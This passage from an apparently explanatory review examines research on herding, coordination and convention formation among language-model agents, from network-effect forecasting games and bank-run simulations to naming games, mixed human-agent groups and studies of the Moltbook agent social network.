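Hashemi and colleagues found that models with higher scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, herded less. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 with sorted lists and −0.55 with counts alone. In De Marzo and colleagues' opinion experiments, by contrast, the larger of two models from the same family usually had the higher majority force, although the difference was pronounced in only one of the three families tested, Qwen2.5. They had also reported earlier that the size of group that can coordinate grows exponentially with a model's language ability. They expect herding to get worse as models improve, while Hashemi and colleagues expect it to decline on simple tasks.

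Part of the conflict comes from treating size and ability as the same thing. Gemma 3 27B followed more than Gemma 3 12B in both experiments. With sorted lists, the correlation between popularity and appeal was 0.43 for the 12B model and 0.18 for the 27B model, though their index scores are almost equal. Gemma 3 4B, which is smaller than both, had the lowest correlation, so there is no steady trend with size. Hussain and Nielbo also found no relation between size and following in their 23 models.

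Reasoning is another likely cause. De Marzo and colleagues turned it off or down to its minimum, whereas the highest scorers in the song experiment all used it. Soffer and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step cut the rate at which they followed a wrong majority from 13.3% to 6.7%. Two DeepSeek models in the song experiment also fit this explanation. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons, and DeepSeek-V3.1, which ran without reasoning, have similar index scores (19 and 21), but with sorted lists the correlation between popularity and appeal was 0.63 for R1 and 0.32 for V3.1.

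Reasoning doesn't account for everything. Among the eight models that answered directly, those with higher scores still tended to stay closer to their independent choices. The rank correlation between score and closeness to appeal, calculated from the published values for sorted lists, is about 0.57, but with only eight models this could be chance. Hussain and Nielbo provide firmer evidence. With reasoning switched off, the more accurate models they tested followed wrong majorities less on MMLU (a correlation of −0.64) and GPQA (−0.49). The correlation was only −0.17 on SimpleQA, where knowing other facts doesn't help a model check the one in question.

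The difference between the tasks therefore probably matters more. A more capable model is better both at reading what the others chose and at judging the options for itself. In the song experiment, it had lyrics to judge, so better judgment could reduce its reliance on the counts. In the opinion experiments, it saw only labels such as "cats" and "dogs", with no arguments or facts to judge. Only its better reading of the others' choices could make a difference there, and that makes a model respond more sharply to the majority.

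In Hussain and Nielbo's study, reasoning made models better both at resisting wrong peers and at accepting correct ones, but only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can derive the answer. It had no effect on either in subjects that depend on recall. Turning reasoning on might therefore do little to the opinion experiments. Running both experiments on the same models, with reasoning on and off, could separate the two causes.

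More capable models still follow their peers on close calls. When both words were among its own common answers, Claude Opus 5.5 was the least affected of Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's six models, but it still moved 33 percentage points towards the participants' word. An agent that can test two forecast services against yesterday's weather has a reason to ignore the usage count. If agents can't test the services and the two listings look equally good, a more capable agent may follow the count as readily as a weaker one.

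## Agents that are paid more when others join

The agents in the opinion and song experiments had nothing to gain from following one another. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave 50 agents a payoff that rises with the number who take part, much as Vasal's players gain from agreeing. The agents forecast one another's choices badly unless they could see a long and regular record of earlier rounds. But the game has only one equilibrium, so even perfect reasoners could not have herded.

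An agent that joins receives

θ + gN − p,

where θ is its private value, g is the strength of the network effect, N is the number of others who join and p is the price. An agent that stays out receives nothing. A forecast service would have payoffs of this form if it charged for each call and improved as more agents used it.

### A forecast that comes true

All the agents choose at the same time, so each has to forecast attendance, N. In a fulfilled-expectation equilibrium, they all make the same forecast, and it comes true when they act on it. A mean field equilibrium is based on the same idea.

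Liu and colleagues illustrate this with six scholars deciding whether to attend a conference. Their private values are 1 to 6, the price is 4.4 and g is 0.5. Scholars 5 and 6 gain from attending even if nobody else does. Scholar 4 can therefore count on two others and gets 4 + 0.5 × 2 − 4.4 = 0.6. Scholar 3 can then count on three others and gets 0.1. Scholar 1 would lose 0.9 even if everybody else came, so scholar 2 can expect at most four others and would lose 0.4. Scholars 3 to 6 therefore attend. Each scholar could work this out if they all knew one another's values and trusted one another to reason the same way.

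### Fifty agents and six prices

In the main experiment, 50 agents running GPT-5 had private values from 0 to 49, and g was either 0.25 or 0.75. For each g, Liu and colleagues chose six prices at which 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 agents would join in equilibrium. Each agent forecast how many would join and then decided whether to join. Error was measured as the root mean square, the square root of the average squared gap between an agent's forecast and the equilibrium number.

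When agents saw no history, the error was 6.7 with weak network effects and 14.0 with strong ones. An agent that answered 25 at every price would have an error of 17.1, so with strong effects the GPT-5 agents did only slightly better. They expected too few participants at low prices and too many at high prices.

A single step of reasoning would produce the same pattern. Each agent would guess that half the others will join, work out how many would gain from joining in that case, and give that number as its forecast. By this reference's calculation, these forecasts would be too low at low prices and too high at high ones, with errors of 4.4 when g is 0.25 and 12.7 when it is 0.75. Differences between agents could account for the rest. Each further step multiplies the remaining error by g, so it takes two steps to get within about one participant of the equilibrium when g is 0.25 and ten when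 it is 0.75.

Some models can carry out ten steps of reasoning if they know how many they need. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) had four models play against opponents that reason a given number of steps ahead. When the models were told the opponent's depth, three of them chose exactly the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 often stopped one step short. When the models had to infer the depth from 30 of the opponent's past actions, accuracy stayed above 80% in one game but fell below 3% in another. The GPT-5 agents had no information about how far the others would reason.

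The agents may also not have known how the others' values were distributed, which they would need to know to calculate the equilibrium. According to the paper, each agent knows the number of agents, the price, g and its own value. The paper does not say that agents know this distribution, as Vasal's players do. Agents with higher private values tended to expect more participants, which would make sense if they used their own value to guess the others'.

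### What a record of earlier rounds adds

In other conditions the price changed from round to round, and agents could see some of what had happened before. The table gives the errors for the shortest and longest histories.

| Path of prices | g = 0.25, shortest | g = 0.25, longest | g = 0.75, shortest | g = 0.75, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 2.2 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
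| Swinging, in ever smaller steps | 15.9 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
| Swinging, in ever larger steps | 17.2 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 9.1 |

The shortest history is one round. Liu and colleagues give the other two lengths as three and six rounds when they describe the experiment, but as seven and 13 when they report the results. Each sequence has only six prices, which is too few for a history of 13 rounds.

Long histories helped most when prices moved steadily in one direction. In those sequences, equilibrium attendance changed by ten participants each round, so an agent could forecast well by continuing the series, without considering the other participants' reasoning. When prices swung up and down, there was no such series to continue. With strong network effects and shrinking swings, agents that saw the longest history made errors about as large as those of agents that saw none. Seeing a single earlier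 round often made forecasts worse, probably because agents relied on an attendance figure from a very different price.

These errors are all in the agents' stated forecasts, and Liu and colleagues do not analyse how many agents joined. If agents act on their forecasts, attendance is closer to equilibrium than the forecasts are, because an error in a forecast changes the value of joining by only g times the error. With weak effects, attendance would fall by about two if every agent's forecast were too low by 6.7. With strong effects, it would fall by about ten if every forecast were too low by 14.

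The researchers also seem to have run each condition only once. The statistical analysis uses 7,800 forecasts, which is exactly 50 agents times six prices times 26 conditions.

### The optimism of six smaller agents

In a smaller study, *How AI Agents Follow the Herd of AI?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the same four researchers found a different error, in which agents overestimated how many would participate. The study used six agents running Qwen models, with private values from 1 to 6, and repeated each sequence of prices ten times. With weak network effects and a constant price, the agents' forecasts approached an equilibrium of six or four participants within a few rounds, but some agents' forecasts stayed too high when the equilibrium was two. With strong effects, forecasts remained too high even though the agents had the record of earlier rounds. When the price had risen to 5.99,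 agents expected about four participants, although the equilibrium stated in the paper was one. The paper calls this "AI optimism".

The equilibrium in that example depends on whether N includes the agent itself. The smaller study defines N as total attendance, which includes the agent. By that definition, scholar 3 gains 3 + 0.75 × 4 − 5.99 = 0.01 from joining scholars 4, 5 and 6, while scholar 2 would lose 0.24 by joining those four. Four scholars therefore attend, as the agents expected. The equilibrium has one participant only if N excludes the agent. Under either definition, agents are too optimistic at the price where all six should attend, because they forecast more than six.

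The larger study has the opposite mismatch. Its text defines N as the number of other participants, but its prices give the stated equilibria only if N includes the agent itself. Changing the definition moves the equilibrium by at most one participant when g is 0.25 and by three when g is 0.75. This shift matters little compared with an error of 14.0, but more compared with an error of 5.0.

### Why no herd could form, and what changes above g = 1

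The following working is also this reference's own. Suppose that private values are one unit apart and the highest is H. If k agents join in equilibrium, they must be the k agents with the highest values. The last of them has a private value of H − (k − 1) and is joined by k − 1 others, so its payoff is

H − (1 − g)(k − 1) − p.

For k to be an equilibrium, this payoff must be zero or more, and the next agent must lose by joining. When g is below 1, the payoff falls with every agent added, so it can turn negative only once, and the game has a single equilibrium at any price. At the lowest price in the experiment, all 50 agents join, but only because the price is so low. Everyone staying away is not an equilibrium at that price.

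When g is above 1, each additional agent gains more from joining than the one before it, despite its lower private value. In equilibrium, therefore, either everyone joins or nobody does. Suppose g is 1.5 and the price is 60. If all 50 agents join, even the one with a private value of 0 gains 1.5 × 49 − 60 = 13.5. If nobody joins, the agent with the highest value would lose 11 by joining alone. Both outcomes are equilibria at this price, and at any other price above 49 and up to 73.5.

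The outcome now depends on what agents expect. If they assume that last round's attendance will repeat, a count of 25 leads to 27 participants, then 30, and eventually all 50. A count of 15 leads to 12, then 8, and eventually none. Running the experiment at these values would show whether agents herd when they earn more by agreeing, which running it at 0.25 and 0.75 could not show.

At g = 1, the benefit of having everyone else join equals the whole spread of private values. The corresponding ratio in Vasal's game is (1 − α)/α, so the two experimental settings are equivalent to α = 0.8 and α = 0.57. Both are above 1/2, the upper limit for herding when preferences do not change with use. *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) similarly derives that, when technical standards compete, an inferior one can keep the whole population only if its network benefit exceeds its disadvantage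 in quality.

### Games with more than one equilibrium

Several experiments from 2026 give language models a choice between equilibria. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open models in a game where ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10. Each player receives twice the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and all players earn the most when everyone chooses 10. Groups of people usually drift down to about 3 or 4, but 64% of the models' play was close to the best outcome.

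Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, found the same tendency in a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating pays best but only if enough others cooperate. Their version required all ten agents to cooperate. Copies of a small Qwen model settled on cooperation, the better equilibrium, whether they saw only a summary of the previous round or every other agent's past actions.

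*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) studies bank runs. In each of up to 12 rounds, 15 agents decided whether to withdraw their deposits. They saw the bank's accounts and total withdrawals one round late. A depositor who stayed to the end received 1.114 per unit deposited if the bank survived, while one who withdrew received 1. If all deposits are equal, the published parameters imply that the bank survives eight withdrawals and fails at the ninth. Yet it failed in 77% of runs. When the bank's finances were more favourable, it still failed in 17 of 20 runs with four of the seven models.

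Withdrawing can be sensible for an agent that expects the others to leave. If the bank fails at the ninth withdrawal, those who stayed get about 0.82, so staying is better only if the bank is more than about 60% likely to survive. But caution alone can't explain the difference from the effort game, which is also risky, since an agent that chooses 10 gets −10 if a single other player chooses 0. The wording probably matters, because Fu and colleagues' prompt includes a reminder that heavy withdrawals may indicate higher risk, and the models' training data contain many accounts of bank runs. However, the experiments also used different models, so the effect of the wording is uncertain.

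No model consistently reached the good or the bad equilibrium. With DeepSeek's model, the bank survived all five runs, but in a similar game, where lenders choose whether to renew a loan, the borrower defaulted in all five. With Claude Sonnet 5, the bank failed every time, but the borrower stayed solvent in three runs out of five.

These bank runs are closer to Vasal's model than the conference game is. The agents face the same choice, see the aggregate, gain more from staying when others stay, and have later rounds to consider. But they lack private types, since they differ in little more than the size of their deposits. Allowing depositors to form coalitions with enforced commitments reduced failures from 77% to 26%. Across all the commitment schemes that Fu and colleagues tried, simulations in which more than 45% of the funds were committed within three rounds succeeded 82% of the time,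 compared with 37% when the share was 10% or less. Agents were more willing to stay when they could see firm evidence that others were staying.

### Whether agents work out the equilibrium

Agents can reach an equilibrium without calculating it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested AI models in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a possible loss. Most models contributed roughly their fair share even when there was no risk and contributing could not raise their payoff. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a fair share at high risk, and it did so once the prompt stated that only its own payoff mattered. The others seem to have followed a default that happens to match an equilibrium at some levels of risk.

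Longer reasoning also does not reliably help agents find the same equilibrium. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the same answer as an unseen partner and varied how much two of the models reasoned. More reasoning did not clearly improve the results. The larger model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose whichever option came first, although the order was random. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, models rewarded for giving different answers often wrote down the correct logic, but two copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

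Larger groups make the problem harder. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), pairs of copies of the same model that were told they were identical beat the equilibrium benchmark in most types of game without communicating. In teams, most models did worse than the benchmark once they had three actions to choose from.

Agents may still approach an equilibrium by learning. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that agents in an infinitely repeated game eventually play almost as they would in some equilibrium. The proof excludes certain games and requires agents to see all past actions, to give some initial weight to the strategies the others actually use, and to respond nearly optimally to their beliefs in the long run. In the conference game, errors were smaller when histories were longer, which is consistent with this kind of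 learning.

Vasal's assumption that players work out the equilibrium before they act is therefore a poor description of current language models. Learning could replace that calculation, but Kang's theorem does not identify which equilibrium the agents will approach. The conference game had only one equilibrium. For a forecast service with g above 1, the first few readings of the usage counter could determine whether every agent ends up using it or none does.

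## Agents that see only their own partners and still agree on a name

A naming game also rewards agreement, but it has several equilibria, unlike the conference game, because the players can all settle on any of the available names. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), language-model agents played this game in pairs, and whole populations settled on one name even though the agents weren't shown what the rest of the population did.

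### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

A population usually had 24 agents, all running the same model. At each step, the experimenters drew two at random, and each agent chose one of ten letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed both choices and the points from its last five meetings, but did not mention the population.

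Ashery and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three generations of Meta's Llama. At first several letters were about equally popular, and then one quickly took over. Populations of every model agreed on a letter by round 15, except those running Llama 2, the oldest model, which took longer. If a round is 24 meetings, as in later work by the same group, each agent had met a partner about 30 times by then. In further tests with Llama 3, populations of 200 agents took about the same number of rounds to agree, and agents also agreed when they could choose from the whole alphabet.

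Choosing a forecast service would be the same problem if agents worked in pairs and could share a forecast only when both had called the same service. Suppose there are two services, A and B, and a share μ of the agents calls A. Under the experiment's payoffs, an agent that calls A can expect 100μ − 50(1 − μ) points from a random partner, which equals 25 + 75m, where m = 2μ − 1. An agent that calls B can expect 25 − 75m. Apart from the constants, this is Vasal's reward with α = 0. Each agent's expected payoff depends on μ even though no agent sees it.

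### How meetings in pairs spread one name

The process is easiest to follow when agents choose between only two letters, Q and M. After its first meeting, a Llama 3.1 agent kept its letter 99.4% of the time if its partner had chosen the same one, and switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time if not.

If agents always followed this rule, they would never reach agreement. When an agent on Q meets one on M, the two swap letters, so the number of agents on each letter stays the same. To reach agreement, agents have to consider more than their last meeting.

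Suppose instead that each agent picks the letter that most of its last five partners used. If 60% of the population uses M, there is a 68% chance that most of an agent's last five partners used M. So after five more meetings each, about 68% of the agents use M, and the share rises to about 81%, 95% and 99.9% over the next three sets of five meetings. A sample of five partners is therefore enough to make the lead grow until nearly every agent uses M, which takes about 20 meetings per agent, or ten rounds.

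In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) used Gemini 2.0 Flash and the same payoffs to test which of two rules better predicts agents' choices. Under fictitious play, an agent works out how often its recent partners used each letter and chooses the best response. Under reinforcement learning, it favours the letter that has earned it the most per use. Fictitious play predicted the choices better at every memory length. However, the researchers had prompted agents to use their history to decide which letter was most likely to succeed next, which comes close to prescribing fictitious play.

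Both rules depend only on the past. A herd in Vasal's model can be complete in the first round, but agreement in the naming game takes many meetings, and the early ones can determine which name wins.

### A favourite that single agents do not show

When Llama 3.1 agents with an empty memory chose between the letters M and Q, they picked M in 5,079 of 10,000 trials, which is close enough to half that the difference could be chance. Yet all 40 populations of these agents agreed on M. All 40 Llama 3 populations did too, although single agents had chosen M slightly less often than Q. With Llama 2, 36 of 40 populations agreed on M. The evidence for Claude is weaker, because only 26 of 40 populations agreed on M, and a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

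M's advantage comes from how agents respond to their past meetings. An agent that played M and then Q, and was mismatched both times, plays M next with probability 85%. An agent that played Q and then M, and was also mismatched both times, plays Q next with probability 45% and M with probability 55%. If agents treated the letters alike, it would play Q with probability 85%. If these two agents have just met each other, one of them played M in that meeting, but on average 0.85 + 0.55 = 1.4 of them will play M in their next, so meetings like this keep adding users of M.

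Ashery and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction training, so instruction training is not the cause. They conclude that studying isolated agents does not easily reveal the group's bias, which is true when the agents have no history. But each agent has the preference, and an experimenter could find it by giving a single agent every possible history and recording its choices.

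### Chance in small groups and certainty in large ones

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated populations far too large to run with live models. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers five meetings can have 1,365 possible histories. For each history, they recorded how likely four models were to choose each word, and they used these probabilities to run the simulations. In three test cases, the simulations closely matched populations of live agents.

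The experiments used 11 pairs of words, such as "he" and "she". Meetings between agents could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. For example, Llama 3.1 agents on their own preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay".

In a small population, a word that gets ahead in the first few meetings soon fills most agents' memories, so either word can win. In a larger population, these chance leads average out. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of populations that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as population size increased. The size at which the same word always wins varied from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

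For an infinite population, Flint and colleagues derive the equation

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

Here x_k is the share of agents with history k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with history i has history k after meeting an agent with history j. The equation corresponds to Vasal's forward equation, but there is no backward equation because the agents do not plan. The starting point therefore determines the whole path, and a large population that starts with empty memories can reach only one outcome. Often the other word would also be stable if everyone already used it. In Vasal's game, the outcome would depend on which of the two the players expected.

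Agents rewarded for agreeing do not always agree. Large populations of Llama agents stayed divided between "old" and "young" and between "less" and "more". With "less" and "more", a few dissenting choices are enough to break unanimity on either word.

Even complete agreement can be fragile. Ashery and colleagues started populations in full agreement on Q or M and had some agents use the other letter at every meeting. With Llama 3, one such agent in 48 was enough to overturn agreement on Q, the weaker letter. With Llama 2, it took 16 out of 24 to overturn agreement on M. With Claude, five out of 24 were enough to overturn agreement on either letter, close to the 25% found in experiments with people. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any such agents. As in the opinion groups, how hard it is to overturn a majority depends on the model and on which option the majority holds.

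### Agents that keep meeting the same partners

Random pairing gives every agent a small but fair sample of the population, whereas deployed agents may deal repeatedly with the same few partners. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same recorded probabilities to simulate 1,000 to 100,000 agents that could meet only their neighbours on a network.

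Populations running the model QwQ-32B took up to 12 times as long to agree when each agent had four neighbours as with random pairing, but at most 1.8 times as long when each had 16. Across all four models, populations reached agreement in every run on every network for 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, and in 40 of those the same word usually won on every network. In one case fixed neighbours helped, as Llama populations that never agreed on "old" or "young" with random pairing always did when each agent had four fixed neighbours. They failed again when the simulation kept reshuffling the neighbours.

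Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found more lasting division. They gave each of 16 agents three fixed partners and a choice of ten letters. In networks with tight clusters or long paths between agents, partners chose the same letter in about 90% of late meetings, but the population still used several letters. An agent in a cluster that has agreed on its own letter almost always matches its partners, so it sees no evidence that other agents use a different letter, though a count of each letter's use across the population would show this immediately.

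Differences between the two studies could explain their results. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert stopped after 100 rounds, while Passaro and colleagues allowed up to 100,000. Passaro and colleagues also used only two words and linked agents at random, which leaves few tight clusters. For a population choosing between two forecast services, fixed partners would probably delay agreement more often than prevent it. With many services and closed groups of partners, several services could stay in use for a long time.

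In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment, agents that remembered ten meetings left more letters in use than agents that remembered two. Agents with longer memories still remember letters that their partners have since given up.

### Whether the prompt tells agents to coordinate

Ashery and colleagues tell each agent that it is playing a "partnership game" in which matching choices earn points, and that examining the history is important. *The PIMMUR Principles* requires *minimal control*, which rules out instructions that determine a result in advance. The prompt comes close to breaking this requirement for agreement within a pair, since matching is plainly the way to score.

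The prompt does not mention a population, let alone ask for agreement across one, and it does not recommend a letter. Llama 3 populations still agreed, and still favoured one option, when a bullet-point prompt left out the word "partnership" and random strings of characters replaced the letters. A model cannot have learned from published naming games which random string should win. The prompt also did not reliably make agents cooperate. Ashery and colleagues report that some treated the partner as an opponent and gave up points to harm it.

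The prompt is also misleading, because it describes 100 rounds with a single "Player 2" when the partner keeps changing. An agent has more reason to copy its partner's last choice if it believes it will keep meeting that partner than if it knows it is meeting strangers. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert told agents that they would be paired with another agent in each round, and most pairs still learned to match, so that part of the result does not depend on the false description.

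Neither experiment tested agents without the points. Since the opinion groups followed majorities with no reward, some of the agreement on names may come from the same tendency to follow the majority. Rewarding agents for choosing *different* names would show how much, because agents that respond to the reward would stop matching their partners.

### Conventions in groups of people and agents

All the populations so far ran a single model, so their members had no differing tastes to give up, whereas people and agents describe the same picture differently. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, formed groups of 24 from people and agents running Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which can read images. In each of 40 rounds, randomly paired partners each wrote one sentence about the same abstract figure, then saw each other's sentence and a score for their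 similarity. The experimenters paid the human participants according to this score and told them that a partner might be an AI.

The table shows how similar the group's final descriptions were on average, where 1 means identical in meaning.

| Share of agents | People in the group | Final similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 |
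| 75% | 6 | 0.73 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a few agents help a group agree, a moderate share disrupts it and a large share restores agreement on the agents' terms. But judging by the number of participants, they tested each share in only one group, and all the groups described the same figure. In a population of 24, early meetings can change the outcome, so a second group with the same share of agents might have had a different result. The statistical tests compare individuals within these groups, so they cannot rule this out.

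The direction of influence is better supported, because it was the same in three groups. Wherever agents made up a third or more of the group, people moved further towards the agents' first descriptions than agents moved towards the people's. At one third, people were still the majority, but the agents' descriptions were much alike from the start and changed less from round to round, so the agents acted a little like a committed minority. When Chen and colleagues used a smaller model that could not keep its descriptions consistent, with agents again a third of the group, final similarity was 0.73 instead of 0.53, and the agents had less influence on the ideas in the descriptions.

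The groups also agreed on different kinds of descriptions. In the group with 12.5% agents, the final descriptions used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while in the group with 75% agents they listed triangles and squares. The six people in the 75% group ended up using descriptions like the agents', but they agreed with the group's final description less than people in the 12.5% group did. Similarly, players in Vasal's herd who prefer the other product still choose the majority's.

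## Moltbook, a social network of deployed agents with no common choice to make

Vasal's model does not fit the agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, because they have no common choice to make. They can write about anything, whereas agents in the naming game picked from a list of letters and agents in the song experiment picked from 48 titles. Two large studies of the site produced findings that seem to conflict but can both be right. One found that agents hardly influenced one another, and the other found that they responded to rewards and adopted the norms of their communities.

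### How the site works and who runs the agents

Moltbook copies the design of the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in communities, comment on posts and vote them up or down, while people are only supposed to watch. The agents can see the vote totals, and the feed can rank posts by score.

An agent's owner installs OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs a language-model agent on the owner's computer, and then adds Moltbook to it. The agent regularly downloads a checklist from the site and carries it out (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026, *Form Without Function*). It reads the feed and may comment or write a post. It did this every few hours at first, then every 30 minutes from 5 February. The agent also has its own instructions, which the owner writes.

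Moltbook soon reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but most never wrote anything. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted 184,909 that posted or commented between 27 January and 6 October. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell to less than a tenth of that. Meta bought the site on 10 March, according to *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026). By October, agents were still writing about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents became active each day.

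The number of people behind these accounts is uncertain. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and that the site had no way to check whether an agent was acting on its own. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 accounts on the social network X linked to Moltbook agents, nearly all of them each linked to only one agent, and concluded that nobody was running agents in bulk. But 71% of those X accounts had a default picture and no description, and one person can open many such accounts.

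### The study that found interaction without influence

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for signs that agents changed one another. Their data run from the launch to 8 February and contain 290,251 posts by 38,830 authors and 1.8 million comments. They converted each post into a vector (a list of numbers) that represents its meaning, then compared posts using a similarity score, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

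After the first few days, each day's posts had almost the same average. Individual posts remained very different from one another, and new phrases kept replacing old ones.

However, a stable average is not evidence that the agents agree. If two posts have an average similarity of 0.1 and each day's N posts come from the same mixture, the similarity between two daily averages is about 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/N). That is 0.53 for ten posts a day and 0.999 for 10,000. Agents that never read one another would produce the same stable average, and the growing number of posts could explain why it took a few days to appear.

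The tests of individual agents are more informative. For agents with at least ten posts, Li and colleagues compared the first half of each agent's posts with the second half. The posts changed modestly, and those of the most active agents changed least. Agents moved away from the site's average as often as towards it.

To test for feedback, the researchers divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of, for example, ten and checked whether the next group moved towards the posts with the highest scores and away from those with the lowest. It did neither, and shuffling the scores at random barely changed the results. The researchers also compared about 20 posts from before and after an agent commented on somebody else's post. The agent's posts did not become more like the one it had commented on.

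No lasting leaders emerged either. Li and colleagues ranked agents each day with PageRank, which gives an agent a high score if it receives attention from other high-scoring agents. Only a handful stood out on any day, and they changed from day to day. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only one received valid recommendations, and those were inconsistent with each other. This test is weak because 30 of the 45 posts got no comments, so we can't tell whom the agents would have named.

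### The study that found norms and responses to rewards

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) merged ten public datasets covering 148,335 agents and about a million posts from 27 January to 28 February. In each of 189 communities with at least 100 posts, they grouped posts with similar meanings. They then used a language model to classify whether the ten most typical posts in each group followed a clear pattern. The model identified a pattern in 406 of the 861 groups, and 69% of the communities had at least one such group.

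This test for a norm is easy to pass, because the ten posts nearest the middle of a group are bound to be alike and a community needs only one such group. When Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted the posts of 863 communities by topic, 92.5% of the communities contained nearly every topic in similar proportions, so a community can have one recognisable kind of post without having a common subject.

The complaints are better evidence that agents recognised norms. When automated messages for trading tokens spread across the site, agents in communities devoted to other subjects wrote 886 posts about them, 305 of which were complaints. Some of the complaints came from communities the messages had not reached.

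To study rewards, Feng and colleagues found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated what share of the agent's posts came after it. The share was about 60% for agents with the most karma, the site's running score of approval, and about 35% for agents in the middle of the karma ranking. Feng and colleagues conclude that votes encourage agents to post.

Part of this difference may be due to how many posts each agent has. If votes had no effect, an agent's most upvoted post would be equally likely to fall anywhere in its history, and on average (n − 1)/(2n) of its n posts would come later. That is 33% for an agent with three posts and almost 50% for one with a hundred. Agents with little karma often have few posts, so their share should be lower anyway. Encouragement could explain why the share exceeds 50% among the most popular agents, but so could an early success during the launch, when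 more agents were there to vote.

For 71% of 9,214 agents, posts also became less similar to the agent's profile after its most upvoted post. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. However, similarity declined over time anyway, and the token messages, which have little to do with most profiles, became common partway through the month. Shuffling the votes, as Li and colleagues did, would show how much of the decline was due to rewards.

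### How both findings can hold

The two studies measured different kinds of change. An agent can post more after a success without changing what it writes about. It can also drift away from its profile without drifting towards the posts that earned votes. A community can have a norm without any member adapting, if agents that already write that way choose to post there or if the members follow the same instructions.

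Common instructions explain some of the uniformity. In the data of Zerhoudi and colleagues, 63% of all posts went to one community, "general", which was named in every posting example in the site's instruction files. Around 1 March, a new checklist told agents not to post merely because time had passed, and daily posts fell from about 34,000 to 18,000. The effect of an earlier rule against promoting cryptocurrency in "general" is less clear. The number of such posts there fell by 83%, but their share fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because other posts became rarer too. By Bikhchandani and Sharma's test, agreement that comes from common instructions is "spurious" herding.

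The checklist may also explain why agents did not adapt to feedback. Until the March version, it had no step for checking responses to an agent's own posts. Many agents in Li and colleagues' sample may never have seen their scores, so the test cannot show whether they would have ignored scores they had seen.

Influence may also be too brief for that study to detect, since a comparison of 20 posts before and after a comment would miss an influence that ends with the comment. Feng and colleagues found that 13.7% of comments on hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% on other posts. Some subjects may simply provoke hostility, but an agent could also pick up the tone of what it reads. *Got a Secret?* (2026), which studies how agents reveal private information about their users, concludes that agents can be influenced by a community's norms just by reading its posts, without adopting those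 norms permanently.

Li and colleagues also excluded any post that appeared in identical form more than 1,000 times. This is reasonable for a study of conversation, but it removes some of the site's most uniform behaviour from the data.

### Short-lived agents and unknown owners

Both studies cover little more than the launch, when few agents stayed for long. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 93% of agents with at least five actions had stopped before the last two days of the study's 40-day record. A feedback test with groups of ten needs at least 20 posts from an agent, but the average author in Li and colleagues' sample wrote between seven and eight. The result therefore describes an unusually active minority, some of whom may have been simple scripts. The busiest agent that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined acted 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions.

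Later data show that only some early patterns lasted. Throughout eight months of data, De Marzo and colleagues found that the rate of new comments on a post fell roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age, as on human social media. But the distribution of comments across posts changed shape after the launch. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) uses data up to the end of July and finds that Moltbook still differs from Reddit in how its members interact and in how their social ties relate to what they write about. None of this work repeats the tests for adaptation on agents that stayed for months.

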